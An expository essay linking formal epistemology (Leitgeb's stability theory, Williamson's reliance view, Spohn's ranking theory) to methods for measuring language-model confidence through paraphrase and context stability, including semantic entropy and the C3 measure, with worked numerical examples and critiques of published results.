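In the ten-ticket lottery, "ticket 1 loses" has a probability of 0.9. If she learns that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 won, the probability that ticket 1 lost falls to 0.5. That is not above 1/2, so the claim is not stable. The same is true of every other ticket. The only stable set contains all ten tickets, so she believes that some ticket wins but has no belief about which one, and this avoids the contradiction.

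The theory can also permit a belief at a much lower credence. Suppose someone's credences about who directed *Fight Club* are 0.6 for Fincher, 0.3 for Tarantino and 0.1 for Coppola.

| Possibilities left open | Least probable one | Total probability outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fincher | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes, with a threshold of 0.6 |
| Fincher or Tarantino | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes, with a threshold of 0.9 |
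| Fincher or Coppola | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| All three | 0.1 | 0 | Yes, with a threshold of 1 |

A person may believe that Fincher directed the film with a credence of only 0.6, but may not believe that ticket 1 will lose a fair ten-ticket lottery with one winner, even with a credence of 0.9. The first belief is permitted because Fincher is more likely to be the director than all his rivals combined. The 0.9 for ticket 1 losing is the sum of nine small possibilities, one for each other ticket winning, and learning that eight of them are false would lower it to 0.5.

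Three of the sets are stable, so the theory needs a way to choose among them. In an earlier version, and in a similar theory by Horacio Arló-Costa and Arthur Paul Pedersen, a rational person always adopts the strongest belief available, here that Fincher directed the film. In the 2014 version, the choice depends on what is at stake, what interests her and what she is paying attention to. If a large bet depended on the answer, she might believe only that the director wasn't Coppola.

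The theory could also be used to measure degrees of firmness, by how far information compatible with a belief could lower its credence. The belief that it was Fincher can't fall below 0.6. The belief that it was Fincher or Tarantino starts at 0.9 and can't fall below 0.75, its value if she learns that the director was Tarantino or Coppola. But the test leaves out information that contradicts the belief, so two people could both pass it even though one might give up Fincher on a stranger's word and the other would want to see the credits first.

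### Statistics, coins and updating

Staffel (2016) tests the theory against two judgements that many philosophers share: that it is irrational to believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, and irrational to form a full belief on purely statistical evidence. In a well-known example of the second, a bus hits your car at night. In one version, you know only that the blue bus company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue. Your credence that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both versions, but only the witness's report seems to justify believing it. Courts make a similar distinction and have refused to convict on statistics alone.

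The theory handles both cases well. If there are 100 buses in the city, the first case is like a lottery in which each bus has a probability of 0.01, and "a blue bus did it" is unstable for the same reason as "ticket 1 loses". In the case with the witness, it is natural to consider just two possibilities, blue at 0.9 and red at 0.1, so "a blue bus did it" is stable.

Uneven lotteries are harder for the stability theory. Staffel describes a lottery whose six tickets have winning chances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The first two form a stable set, because 0.3 is more than the 0.2 left over. The owner of ticket 3 may therefore believe that it will lose, at a credence of 0.89, although the owner of a ticket in the fair lottery may not believe that theirs will lose at 0.9. Staffel then applies the same numbers to six people leaving a soccer match, one of whom jumped the fence without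 paying. The only evidence is the share of fence-jumpers in the section where each person sat. The theory lets you conclude from seating alone that four of the six are innocent.

Leitgeb could reply that the situation raises the threshold to 1 whenever the evidence is only statistical. Staffel objects that stakes, interests and attention would then determine what a person may believe, with or without the stability condition. A defender can answer that stability is still necessary for rational belief, because the situation selects only among candidates that meet the stability condition.

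Her final objection is to that answer, and concerns how people divide up the possibilities. If the person in the three-directors example also wonders how an unrelated coin landed, she has six possibilities, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. "Fincher" still adds up to 0.6, but each of its halves has only 0.30, which is less than the 0.4 outside. The set is no longer stable, so she is no longer allowed to believe that Fincher directed the film, though she has learned nothing about films. In Staffel's own example, a belief with a credence of 0.76 is lost in the same way.

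Dividing the possibilities more coarsely has the opposite effect. If someone in the fair lottery considers only whether ticket 1 wins or loses, "loses" is stable at 0.9. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on the division, and can add that some divisions are more natural than others. For example, the tickets are separate possibilities in a lottery, while a coin is irrelevant to a question about directors. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on what makes a division natural, which the mathematics doesn't determine. The coin is also like an irrelevant sentence about library opening hours placed before a question in a prompt. Taken strictly, the theory implies that a model isn't at fault if it drops a correct answer because of such a sentence, which seems wrong.

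Learning raises a separate difficulty. Bayesians update by conditioning, replacing each credence with the credence given the new evidence. Logicians revise full beliefs by different rules, the best known of which are the AGM rules, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Ideally, a person would reach the same beliefs whether she updated her credences and then derived her beliefs from them, or derived her beliefs first and then revised them. Mierzewski (2018) explains in *Probabilistic Stability* that a theorem by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly rules this out for AGM revision under any rule, including Leitgeb's, that derives beliefs from credences and meets some modest requirements.

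A small change to the directors example shows the conflict. Suppose her credences are 0.5 for Fincher, 0.3 for Tarantino and 0.2 for Coppola. Fincher alone is not stable, because his 0.5 doesn't exceed the combined 0.5 of the other two, so her strongest stable belief is "Fincher or Tarantino". Now she learns that it wasn't Coppola. She already believed that, so the AGM rules require no change in her beliefs. But conditioning raises Fincher to 0.625 and Tarantino to 0.375, which makes Fincher alone stable and gives her a new belief.

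In this example, raising the stability threshold from 1/2 to 0.65 when the news arrives would remove the new belief and restore agreement. Mierzewski shows that raising the threshold doesn't always work, and offers a different way to restore agreement for people who have lost some of their probabilistic information. Suppose she remembers that Fincher and Tarantino were equally plausible and Coppola less so, but has forgotten the numbers. She could fill them in with the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most even one that fits what she remembers. It gives Fincher and Tarantino the same probability, so learning that it wasn't Coppola leaves them at 0.5 each and creates no new belief, as the AGM rules require. This explains when AGM revision makes sense for a Bayesian, but it doesn't help someone who still has her original credences.

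### Reliance, entrenchment and ranks

Other philosophers don't derive full belief from credence. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, argues that no credence is high enough to amount to full belief. Suppose Lottie holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets. Her credence that it will lose is 0.9999, and she bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. On Williamson's view, she was not mistaken about anything, because she believed that the chance of losing was 0.9999, which was true. If her credence had been a belief that the ticket would lose, she would have been wrong.

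In a second case, Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance of at least one tails and her credence in it are both exactly 1, but an endless run of heads is still possible, and she withholds belief. Williamson admits that infinite sequences of tosses are remote from ordinary life, but jurors are in a similar position when they let the evidence raise their credence in a defendant's guilt but hold off believing it until the closing arguments.

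For Williamson, full belief (he calls it outright belief) is a disposition to rely on a claim as a premise when deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the premise that her chance of losing is 0.9999, not on the premise that she will lose. This disposition comes in degrees. Someone might rely on "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" in a pub quiz but look it up before printing it in an encyclopedia. Williamson suggested in 2000 that the higher the stakes at which a person is willing to rely on a claim, the higher her degree of full belief in it. *Practical reasoning and degrees of outright belief* develops this suggestion.

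Checking for reliance on a claim is a different test from asking the same question again. To apply this test to a language model, a researcher would check whether the model uses the claim when working on another task, and whether it still does so when more depends on the result. Reliance can also mislead. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics in their calculations because it is a good enough approximation, even though they know it is strictly false. Williamson therefore requires more than occasional reliance, namely that a believer be disposed to treat the claim as she treats things she knows.

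Epistemic entrenchment, which Gärdenfors and Makinson introduced in 1988, is closer to the everyday idea of firmness. It ranks a person's beliefs by how reluctant she would be to give them up. Suppose she believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and that he directed *Seven*, and then learns that the two films had different directors. She can't keep both beliefs, so she gives up the less entrenched one. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker part, since giving up that part is enough to give up the whole. By contrast, if two independent claims each have probability 0.9, their conjunction has probability 0.81, and adding more such claims lowers it further. Entrenchment therefore avoids the arithmetic behind the lottery problem. But it only ranks beliefs and doesn't measure how much firmer one is than another.

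According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the idea behind frameworks of this kind is that an adequate description of someone's state of belief must include both everything she currently believes and how she would revise those beliefs if she learned something new.

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, which also dates from 1988, assigns numbers to firmness of belief. Each possibility gets a rank of disbelief, a whole number starting from 0, and at least one possibility must have rank 0. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. A person believes a claim if its negation has a rank above 0, and that rank is the firmness of her belief. To update on evidence for a claim, one adds the strength of the evidence to the rank of every possibility in which the claim is false, then subtracts the lowest resulting rank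 from all the ranks so that the lowest is 0 again.

Suppose someone gives Fincher rank 0, Tarantino rank 2 and Coppola rank 5. She believes that Fincher directed the film, with a firmness of 2. Then she finds evidence that it was Tarantino:

| | Before | Evidence of strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fincher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tarantino | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coppola | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
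| What she believes | Fincher | Fincher | Fincher or Tarantino | Tarantino |

Weak evidence halves the firmness of her belief but doesn't remove it. Evidence of strength 2 is exactly enough to remove it, and stronger evidence makes her believe the opposite. Matthias Hild and Spohn linked ranks to observable behaviour in 2008. They showed that the pattern in which a person loses beliefs, when she has to give up one after another, determines her ranks up to the choice of a unit.

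A credence of 0 in a claim is complete conviction that it is false, whereas a firmness of 0 means only that the person doesn't believe it. Genin describes scales of this second type as Baconian, after Francis Bacon, because they run from no evidence to proof, while probabilities run from disproof to proof. A stability score looks more like a Baconian scale. If a model named a different director after every rewording, that would suggest it had no settled view rather than that it firmly rejected Fincher.

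On another view, belief itself doesn't come in degrees, and what varies is a feeling that accompanies it. Being more confident of one answer than another is like having a name on the tip of one's tongue, in that the feeling is about the state of one's own mind. It is not a stronger or weaker version of the belief. Frank Ramsey raised the classic objection in 1926: people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted, so the intensity of a feeling is a poor guide to how strongly they believe something. A defender could reply that this supports the view, because it only shows that feelings and beliefs are separate. If the view is right, neither output probabilities nor stability tests measure confidence understood as a feeling.

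### Is surviving a rewording part of belief?

Because a model's output probabilities change with the wording of a question, Keeling and Street briefly consider a measure that samples its answers to several wordings of the same question. They add that this measure would need independent theoretical motivation, meaning some reason to expect the results to reliably show signs of the model's credence.

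Leitgeb's stability theory makes stability part of rational belief, but its condition concerns stability under new information, and a paraphrase contains none. A sentence and its paraphrase are true in the same possibilities, so the theory treats them as one claim with one credence. Genin notes that most formal models of belief require a rational person to take the same attitude to logically equivalent sentences. These theories assume that beliefs survive rewording, and they measure firmness by how beliefs respond to new evidence.

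That suggests using paraphrase tests to check whether a model has a belief at all. An attitude that came and went with the wording would be a reaction to certain sentences, and hardly an attitude to the claim that Fincher directed the film. On this argument, surviving a rewording is part of having a belief, and has little to do with how firm the belief is.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a way to test the argument. They ask when a pattern of activity inside a model deserves to count as something like a belief, and propose four conditions, each of which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

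- Accuracy means that the pattern marks claims correctly as true or false on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence means that the marks are logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. They should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning.
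- Uniformity means that the same method of reading the pattern works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use means that the model draws on the pattern, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces text.

On this account, coherence is part of what a belief is, and it includes staying the same when a statement is reworded. Another reason given for requiring coherence is that nobody could say what a model really believed if it marked "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" very differently. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that isolated "beliefs" which failed to fit together would not be beliefs at all. The coherence need not be perfect, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. A person can also believe something and fail to recognise it in an unfamiliar wording, so one changed answer is only weak evidence that a model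 lacks a belief.

Coherence is only one of the conditions, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that it is not enough on its own to identify belief. A pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe would be just as coherent as one that tracked truth. Accuracy is not enough either. In earlier work, they examined probes, small separate models that other researchers had trained to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

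If a model names Fincher in nine wordings out of ten, that is some evidence that it meets the coherence condition, though only the part about rewording. If it also usually answers easy film questions correctly, it seems to meet the accuracy condition too. Uniformity is harder to assess from answers, but there is some evidence against it inside models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

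A simple count of answers is weakest as a test of whether a model uses a representation as a belief. A model might have learned to produce "Fincher" whenever *Fight Club* and "director" appear together, and so pass most paraphrase tests without drawing on any view about who made the film. To test for use, researchers change the internal representation and check how the model's answers change. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false made it choose the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model had been using the representation as a belief. This kind of use is close to Williamson's idea of reliance, which rephrasing a question doesn't test.

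Stability under rewording is part of what belief is, in the limited sense that a state must be roughly insensitive to wording to count as a belief about one claim. A researcher's stability score is only evidence about that state, because it comes from a finite set of answers that could have other causes. Whether resisting new information is also part of belief remains open. Herrmann and Levinstein mention Leitgeb's idea that new information should not generally make a model drop certain beliefs within a conversation, but they leave it out of their conditions, partly because philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should fit together over time than at one moment.

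This gives Keeling and Street part of the rationale they asked for. Varying the wording is a reasonable check that there is a single attitude to measure, but that doesn't make the share of wordings under which the model keeps its answer a credence. If a perfectly coherent model had a credence of 0.55 in Fincher and 0.45 in Tarantino, and always gave the likelier answer, it would name Fincher under all ten wordings, just as it would with a credence of 0.99.

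## Stability when the question is reworded or its surroundings change

If a model holds a belief about a claim, its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. To test this, researchers ask the model one question in several framings (the original prompt and reworded or extended versions of it) and score how well the answers agree. This is easy to do, but the meaning of the score depends on details that seem minor, such as how many answers the researcher samples for each framing.

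### The procedure

A full test has five steps:

1. Write reframings of the question. A second language model usually does this, but fixed rules also work, such as replacing "Who" with "Which person".
2. Check that each reframing leaves the correct answer as it was, and drop any that doesn't.
3. Sample several answers to each framing.
4. Group the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy.
5. Score the agreement, for example as the share of all pairs of answers that match.

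In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) made seven versions of a five-option competition problem about a complex number and collected one answer to each. The versions rephrased the opening, put the equation before the question, changed the notation, laid the problem out under headings, turned it into a dialogue, put the options in a table, or translated everything into Chinese. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had correctly answered E to the original. On the seven versions it chose E twice and A three times, and the researchers' program could not extract an answer from the other two responses. The seven responses form 21 pairs. One pair matches on E and three match on A, and a missing answer matches nothing, so the agreement is 4/21, or 0.19.

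In another of their examples, Qwen3-8B first answered an easy algebra problem wrongly, with D, and then answered all seven versions correctly, with B. The score is still a perfect 1, because it measures only whether the seven new answers agree with one another. To find out whether a model keeps a particular answer, a researcher has to compare the new answers with that one, as SPUQ does.

### Spread within framings and between them

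Answers to a set of framings can disagree because the model is unsure under every framing, or because it favours different answers under different framings. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, apply to paraphrases an equation that separates the two:

H(Y) = average of H(Y | f) over the framings f + I(Y; F)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers pooled across all framings, with each framing given equal weight. H(Y | f) is the entropy of the answers to one framing. I(Y; F) is the mutual information between answer and framing, which measures how much knowing the framing helps to predict the answer. It is zero when every framing produces the same distribution of answers.

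The output probabilities for a single prompt give the entropy within that framing, so a researcher needs to change the prompt only to measure the between-framing part, I(Y; F).

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, each in ten framings. For question A, "yes" has a probability of 0.8 in all ten. For question B, "yes" has a probability of 1 in eight framings and 0 in the other two. The average is 0.8 for both, and so both have the same pooled entropy, −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. (Bits come from logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms, as in the earlier examples of semantic entropy, it would be 0.50.)

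| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.8 in all ten framings | 1 in eight, 0 in two |
| Pooled entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Average entropy within framings | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| Entropy due to differences between framings | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Framings whose likeliest answer is "yes" | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The model behaves as if it had a credence of 0.8 in A, however the researcher asks. With B, it is certain under every framing, but under some it is certain that B is true and under others that B is false. An average of 0.8 for B would therefore describe an attitude that the model doesn't show under any of the ten prompts.

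Sampling one answer per framing hides this distinction. Question B then produces eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers. Question A produces the same split on average, and exactly that split in about 30% of runs, so a researcher who sees it can't tell which kind of question she has. Sampling a second answer to each framing nearly always reveals the difference. The two answers always match for B, but for A they differ in about a third of framings, and the chance that all ten pairs match is only 2%.

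Recording only the most likely answer under each framing also discards that answer's probability. Question A gets "yes" ten times out of ten, so it looks perfectly stable. Setting the temperature to 0 has the same effect on one-word answers, because the program then always picks the most likely token. Bao and colleagues used that setting in their standard runs, so their agreement score mostly reflects changes in the most likely answer.

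A few researchers measure the spread from sampling separately from the spread from wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the first by asking each model the same question with ten random seeds, and the second by giving it 30 variants of the prompt at a temperature of 0. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid answers remain, the paper treats the sampling spread as undefined. Counting it as zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly stable.

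The shares of variance due to the prompt and to repeated sampling differ a lot between tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and sampling 34%. A researcher who drew one response per prompt and counted the ideas would mistake a lot of sampling noise for sensitivity to the prompt.

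The names of the two parts can be confusing because papers use them in opposite ways. Statisticians call uncertainty "epistemic" if it comes from a lack of knowledge and "aleatoric" if it comes from chance. Cox and colleagues label the between-framing part epistemic and the within-framing part aleatoric. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) reverses the labels. Its framings are clarifications of the question, so a difference between them may only mean that the question had several readings, while disagreement within one clarification looks more like a lack of knowledge. "Within" and "between" are safer names because they describe the calculation without assuming a cause.

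The calculation alone doesn't show the cause of the uncertainty. An ambiguous prompt can make a model favour different answers under different framings, and can also spread probability over several readings within each framing. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), which tries to separate input ambiguity, gaps in knowledge and randomness in sampling, gives this overlap as a reason not to treat its three measures as parts of one total.

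### Paraphrases and prompt ensembles

In 2023, Gwenyth Portillo Wightman and co-authors published a method that estimates a model's confidence by checking whether its answers stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased. SPUQ followed in 2024, as did methods that rephrase the user's query or clarify it in several ways and then combine the answers.

*Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) varies the text between the question and the answer. The model writes several explanations, and its confidence in an answer is the average probability of that answer after each explanation, with more weight on explanations that the model rates as following from the question. But an explanation is usually an argument for some answer, so the method doesn't test stability under neutral changes.

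Cox and colleagues asked how best to spend a fixed number of answers. They used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They measured the semantic entropy of the pooled answers and how well it separated right from wrong ones:

| How the answers were divided | Total answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 answers to one wording | 6 | 0.756 |
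| 2 answers to each of 3 wordings | 6 | 0.796 |
| 1 answer to each of 6 wordings | 6 | 0.803 |
| 12 answers to one wording | 12 | 0.801 |
| 3 answers to each of 4 wordings | 12 | 0.831 |
| 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 12 | 0.820 |

One answer to each of six wordings did as well as twelve answers to a single wording. Another answer to the same wording only refines the estimate of one distribution, whereas a new wording can show that the model was confident only under the first. The gain from rewording was much smaller on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where the AUROC for six answers rose from 0.602 to 0.620. Cox and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant tokens and changing the system message. Paraphrasing improved the AUROC most, and none of these changes reduced accuracy.

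The benefit also depended on how the model was trained. Cox and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2, a small open model, using 12 answers per question and their own measure of spread. Moving from one wording to six raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. This fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that base models are better calibrated. If answers to one prompt already reflect a base model's uncertainty fairly well, adding other wordings will improve the estimate only slightly.

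Dividing the answers among too many wordings makes it hard to separate sensitivity to the prompt from chance. One answer per wording gives no estimate of the spread within wordings, and with only two, chance differences between the small samples look like sensitivity to the prompt. Cox and colleagues calculate that for a model whose distribution never changes, the between-wording share of the variance will still be about 1/n, where n is the number of answers per wording. With two answers to each framing of question A, about half the variance would therefore appear to lie between framings even if framing had no effect.

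When Llama 2 gave six answers to each of two wordings, the between-wording share was 38% for the chat version and 34% for the base version. Chance alone would produce about 17%, so both versions were sensitive to wording. With two answers to each of six wordings, the shares were 53.5% and 52.8%. Chance alone would produce 50% in that case, so the sensitivity is hard to see.

Cox and colleagues define the model's true distribution for a question as the average over all its wordings, and assume that every wording is equally likely. This gives a single number, but it doesn't provide the argument for averaging that Keeling and Street wanted. An average that gave more weight to the wordings people actually type would produce a different number and be equally defensible.

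Bao and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether several signals from one model predict how hard a problem is for other models, measured by the share of them that get it wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, disagreement across the seven versions had rank correlations of 0.557 and 0.532 with difficulty. Semantic entropy, computed from repeated answers, had correlations of 0.508 and 0.509. The average entropy of the model's next-token distributions over the whole solution had correlations of only 0.262 and 0.236.

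Those figures don't show that stability measures confidence better than output probability does. A problem's difficulty for other models is different from how sure this model is of its answer. Token entropy averaged over a long solution also includes the model's uncertainty about phrasing, so it is a poor proxy for the probability of the final answer. Semantic entropy is a fairer comparison, and its correlations are close to those of disagreement across versions. However, disagreement still correlated with difficulty (0.550 and 0.423) among problems that the tested model had answered correctly, so it can indicate that an answer is weakly held even when it is right.

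### Cross-Contextual Consistency

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) keeps the question fixed and changes the text before it. Its measure, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), compares a model's answers to the question alone with its answers when a neutral sentence comes first. The paper models an LLM as a mixture of views of the world, each with some probability, and treats each context as a way of drawing one of those views. On this account, an answer that stays the same across many contexts is one on which the views agree.

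GPT-4.1 generated the neutral sentences, each 5 to 15 words long. They had to be on the topic of the question without supporting or contradicting any answer. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a sentence saying that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. A question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 might follow one saying that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. A filter removed sentences that were too similar to earlier ones.

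Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers to the bare question and 30 with neutral sentences in front, at a temperature of 1. For short answers, the score comes down to how often pairs of answers match:

C3 = 1 − (W₁ + W₂)/2 + X

W₁ is the chance that two answers to the bare question match, W₂ is the chance that two answers given after neutral sentences match, and X is the chance that an answer from one set matches an answer from the other. Wu and colleagues express this comparison as a distance between distributions, called maximum mean discrepancy. It also works for long answers if a similarity score replaces exact matches.

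Suppose the ten framings of questions A and B are ten neutral sentences. If the bare question A also gets "yes" with a probability of 0.8, W₁, W₂ and X are all 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and C3 is 1. If the bare question B gets "yes" every time, W₁ is 1, W₂ is 0.68 and X is 0.8, so C3 is 0.96. If the bare question B gets "no" every time instead, X falls to 0.2 and C3 to 0.36.

C3 is therefore unaffected by spread that is the same with and without the added sentence. A model that answered "yes" half the time in both conditions would have a C3 of 1, the same as a model that was certain. C3 is a fairly pure measure of how far the context moves the answers, but a high C3 needn't indicate confidence. Differences between the neutral sentences may not show up in C3 either. If half of them made the model certain of "yes" and half made it certain of "no", the pooled answers would look the same as an even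 split on the bare question.

Wu and colleagues ran the main comparison on 16 models and six benchmarks. They counted a question as answered correctly if at least half of the model's answers to it were right. The table gives averages over the 16 models:

| Benchmark | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, C3 | ECE, self-consistency | ECE, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.142 | 0.072 |
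| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.131 | 0.110 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.393 | 0.166 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.382 | 0.338 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.225 | 0.160 |

C3 did better by both measures on every benchmark. Stated confidence was close to useless for ranking, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54. The gain over self-consistency was largest on CommonsenseQA and SVAMP and small on MMLU statistics, where neither score did much better than chance.

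C3's advantage varied between models. On SVAMP, C3 had the higher AUROC for 15 of the 16, and for Mistral Large it rose from 0.769 to 0.947. On SimpleQA, C3 was ahead for ten models, level for one and behind for five, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the stronger models in the test. Within the Llama and Mistral families, C3 generally tracked correctness better in larger models. All 16 models are well behind the current generation, so the size of the advantage in current models is uncertain.

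The drop in ECE on SimpleQA, from 0.393 to 0.166, deserves less weight than the AUROC. The self-consistency score in this comparison is the chance that two answers match, which is only 0.68 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.8. The score's scale is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and a simple rescaling could lower its ECE.

The ECE for C3 is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Other results in the paper imply that the models got at most about a fifth of the SimpleQA questions right. If so, the average C3 was at most 0.4, because a higher average would have produced an ECE above 0.166. But the formula gives values that low only if the model mostly repeats one answer to the bare question and mostly repeats a different one after neutral sentences. A model that was guessing would score near 1. Wu and colleagues normalise all scores to between 0 and 1 before the evaluation, and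 an extra rescaling at that stage might explain the low values.

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing C3 with X alone, the chance that an answer to the bare question matches one given after a neutral sentence. On SimpleQA this did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.813 and an ECE of 0.155. But X falls both when the context changes the answers and when they vary without any change in context. It is 0.68 for question A, whose answer distribution never changes, and 0.80 for question B if the bare question gets "yes". X therefore partly measures ordinary variation, which self-consistency measures without any reframing. The rise in AUROC from 0.792 with self-consistency to 0.813 with X is a more cautious estimate of what the neutral sentences add on SimpleQA.

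The main comparison also has no baseline that reads token probabilities directly. Self-consistency is a partial substitute because it estimates the model's distribution over answers, but comparing C3 with such a baseline would show whether C3 still helps when researchers have the exact probabilities.

Wu and colleagues included a paraphrasing method based on the one from 2023. On all six benchmarks, its average AUROC was slightly lower and its average ECE slightly higher than those of self-consistency, the opposite of what Cox and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues suggest that model-written paraphrases drift from the original meaning. That may be true, but the figures are too odd to support it. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrasing is exactly 0.020 below that for self-consistency in all 16 models, and the ECE is exactly 0.015 above it. Sixteen separate measurements are very unlikely to produce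 identical differences. Similarly, on HumanEval and SimpleQA, each model's four scores all shift by the same amount, to within rounding. The paper doesn't explain these patterns, so its paraphrasing results are not good evidence either way.

### Choices that change the score

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a language model to rate how strong each change to a prompt is, and finds that stronger changes tend to flip more answers. Changes to the question also had more effect than changes to the model's written reasoning. The paper concludes that comparisons are fair only within one type of change. For example, a model that keeps 90% of its answers when a few words are replaced with synonyms is not necessarily more stable than one that keeps 80% when the question is rewritten as a dialogue in Chinese.

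A stability score also needs a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of answers, and the difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues recommend matching the paraphrase and the targeted change on the share of tokens they alter. They also suggest a third condition, in which the researcher samples again from the same prompt. Any stability score needs this condition, because some answers will change even when the prompt stays the same.

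Counting changed answers also misses changes in probability that don't alter the most likely answer. If "yes" goes from 0.95 to 0.85 after a paraphrase, the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore prefer measures that compare the whole distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two equally weighted framings, this divergence equals the between-framing part of the entropy. In this example it is small, about 0.02 bits.

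A model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and this can remove an ambiguity in the original. If the model takes "Who made *Fight Club*?" to be about the director and writes ten versions of "Who directed *Fight Club*?", the answers may all agree, but only on the narrower question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, avoid this with mechanical edits that don't require understanding the question, such as expanding "Who's" to "Who is" or adding "Hey so" at the front. They wanted to detect ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers. Averaged over four datasets, disagreement between answers to the edited questions detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, depending on the model, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for semantic entropy.

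Adding neutral text avoids the problem of paraphrasing, but the text may contain a hint. Wu and colleagues tested for this on the statistics questions by comparing how many of 30 answers were right with and without the added sentences. The differences centred on zero for all 26 models. This rules out a general tendency to help or mislead, but some sentences could still push towards the right answer and others away from it. Wu and colleagues accept that individual sentences may not be perfectly neutral.

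The wording of the sentences seems to have only a small effect on AUROC. On SimpleQA, AUROC was 0.823 when GPT-4.1 wrote them and 0.833 when Qwen3-8B did. Random snippets of web text gave 0.801, still slightly above self-consistency at 0.792. Calibration worsened more, with an ECE of 0.235 for Qwen3-8B and 0.247 for web text.

Measuring stability also requires a rule for deciding which answers match. The score will be too high if the judge misses a real difference, and too low if it treats two wordings of the same answer as different. For numbers and lettered options, exact matching is enough. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, found that exact matching predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy on such tasks. (Their "answer instability" is the spread of five answers to one unchanged prompt, so it measures self-consistency rather than stability under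 reframing.) Missing answers need a rule too. In the complex-number problem, Bao and colleagues counted the two blanks as disagreements, which gave an agreement of 0.19. Dropping the blanks would have left ten pairs, four of them matching, for an agreement of 0.40.

Wu and colleagues found that their estimates settled after about 20 answers per question and used 30 to be safe. The number of framings matters separately, because collecting more answers to the same framings can't reveal a weakness that none of them triggers. If one neutral sentence in 20 would make the model change its answer, a test with ten neutral sentences has a 60% chance of including none that do, and a test with 30 still has a 21% chance.

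C3 requires 60 answers per question, and comparing every pair takes 1,770 judgements, which is why Wu and colleagues needed tens of millions of comparisons. Writing the neutral sentences takes much less computation. Qwen3-8B wrote 6,000, enough for 200 questions, in 32 minutes on one graphics processor. A developer who only wants to flag doubtful answers could use far fewer queries, as Cox and colleagues did with six.

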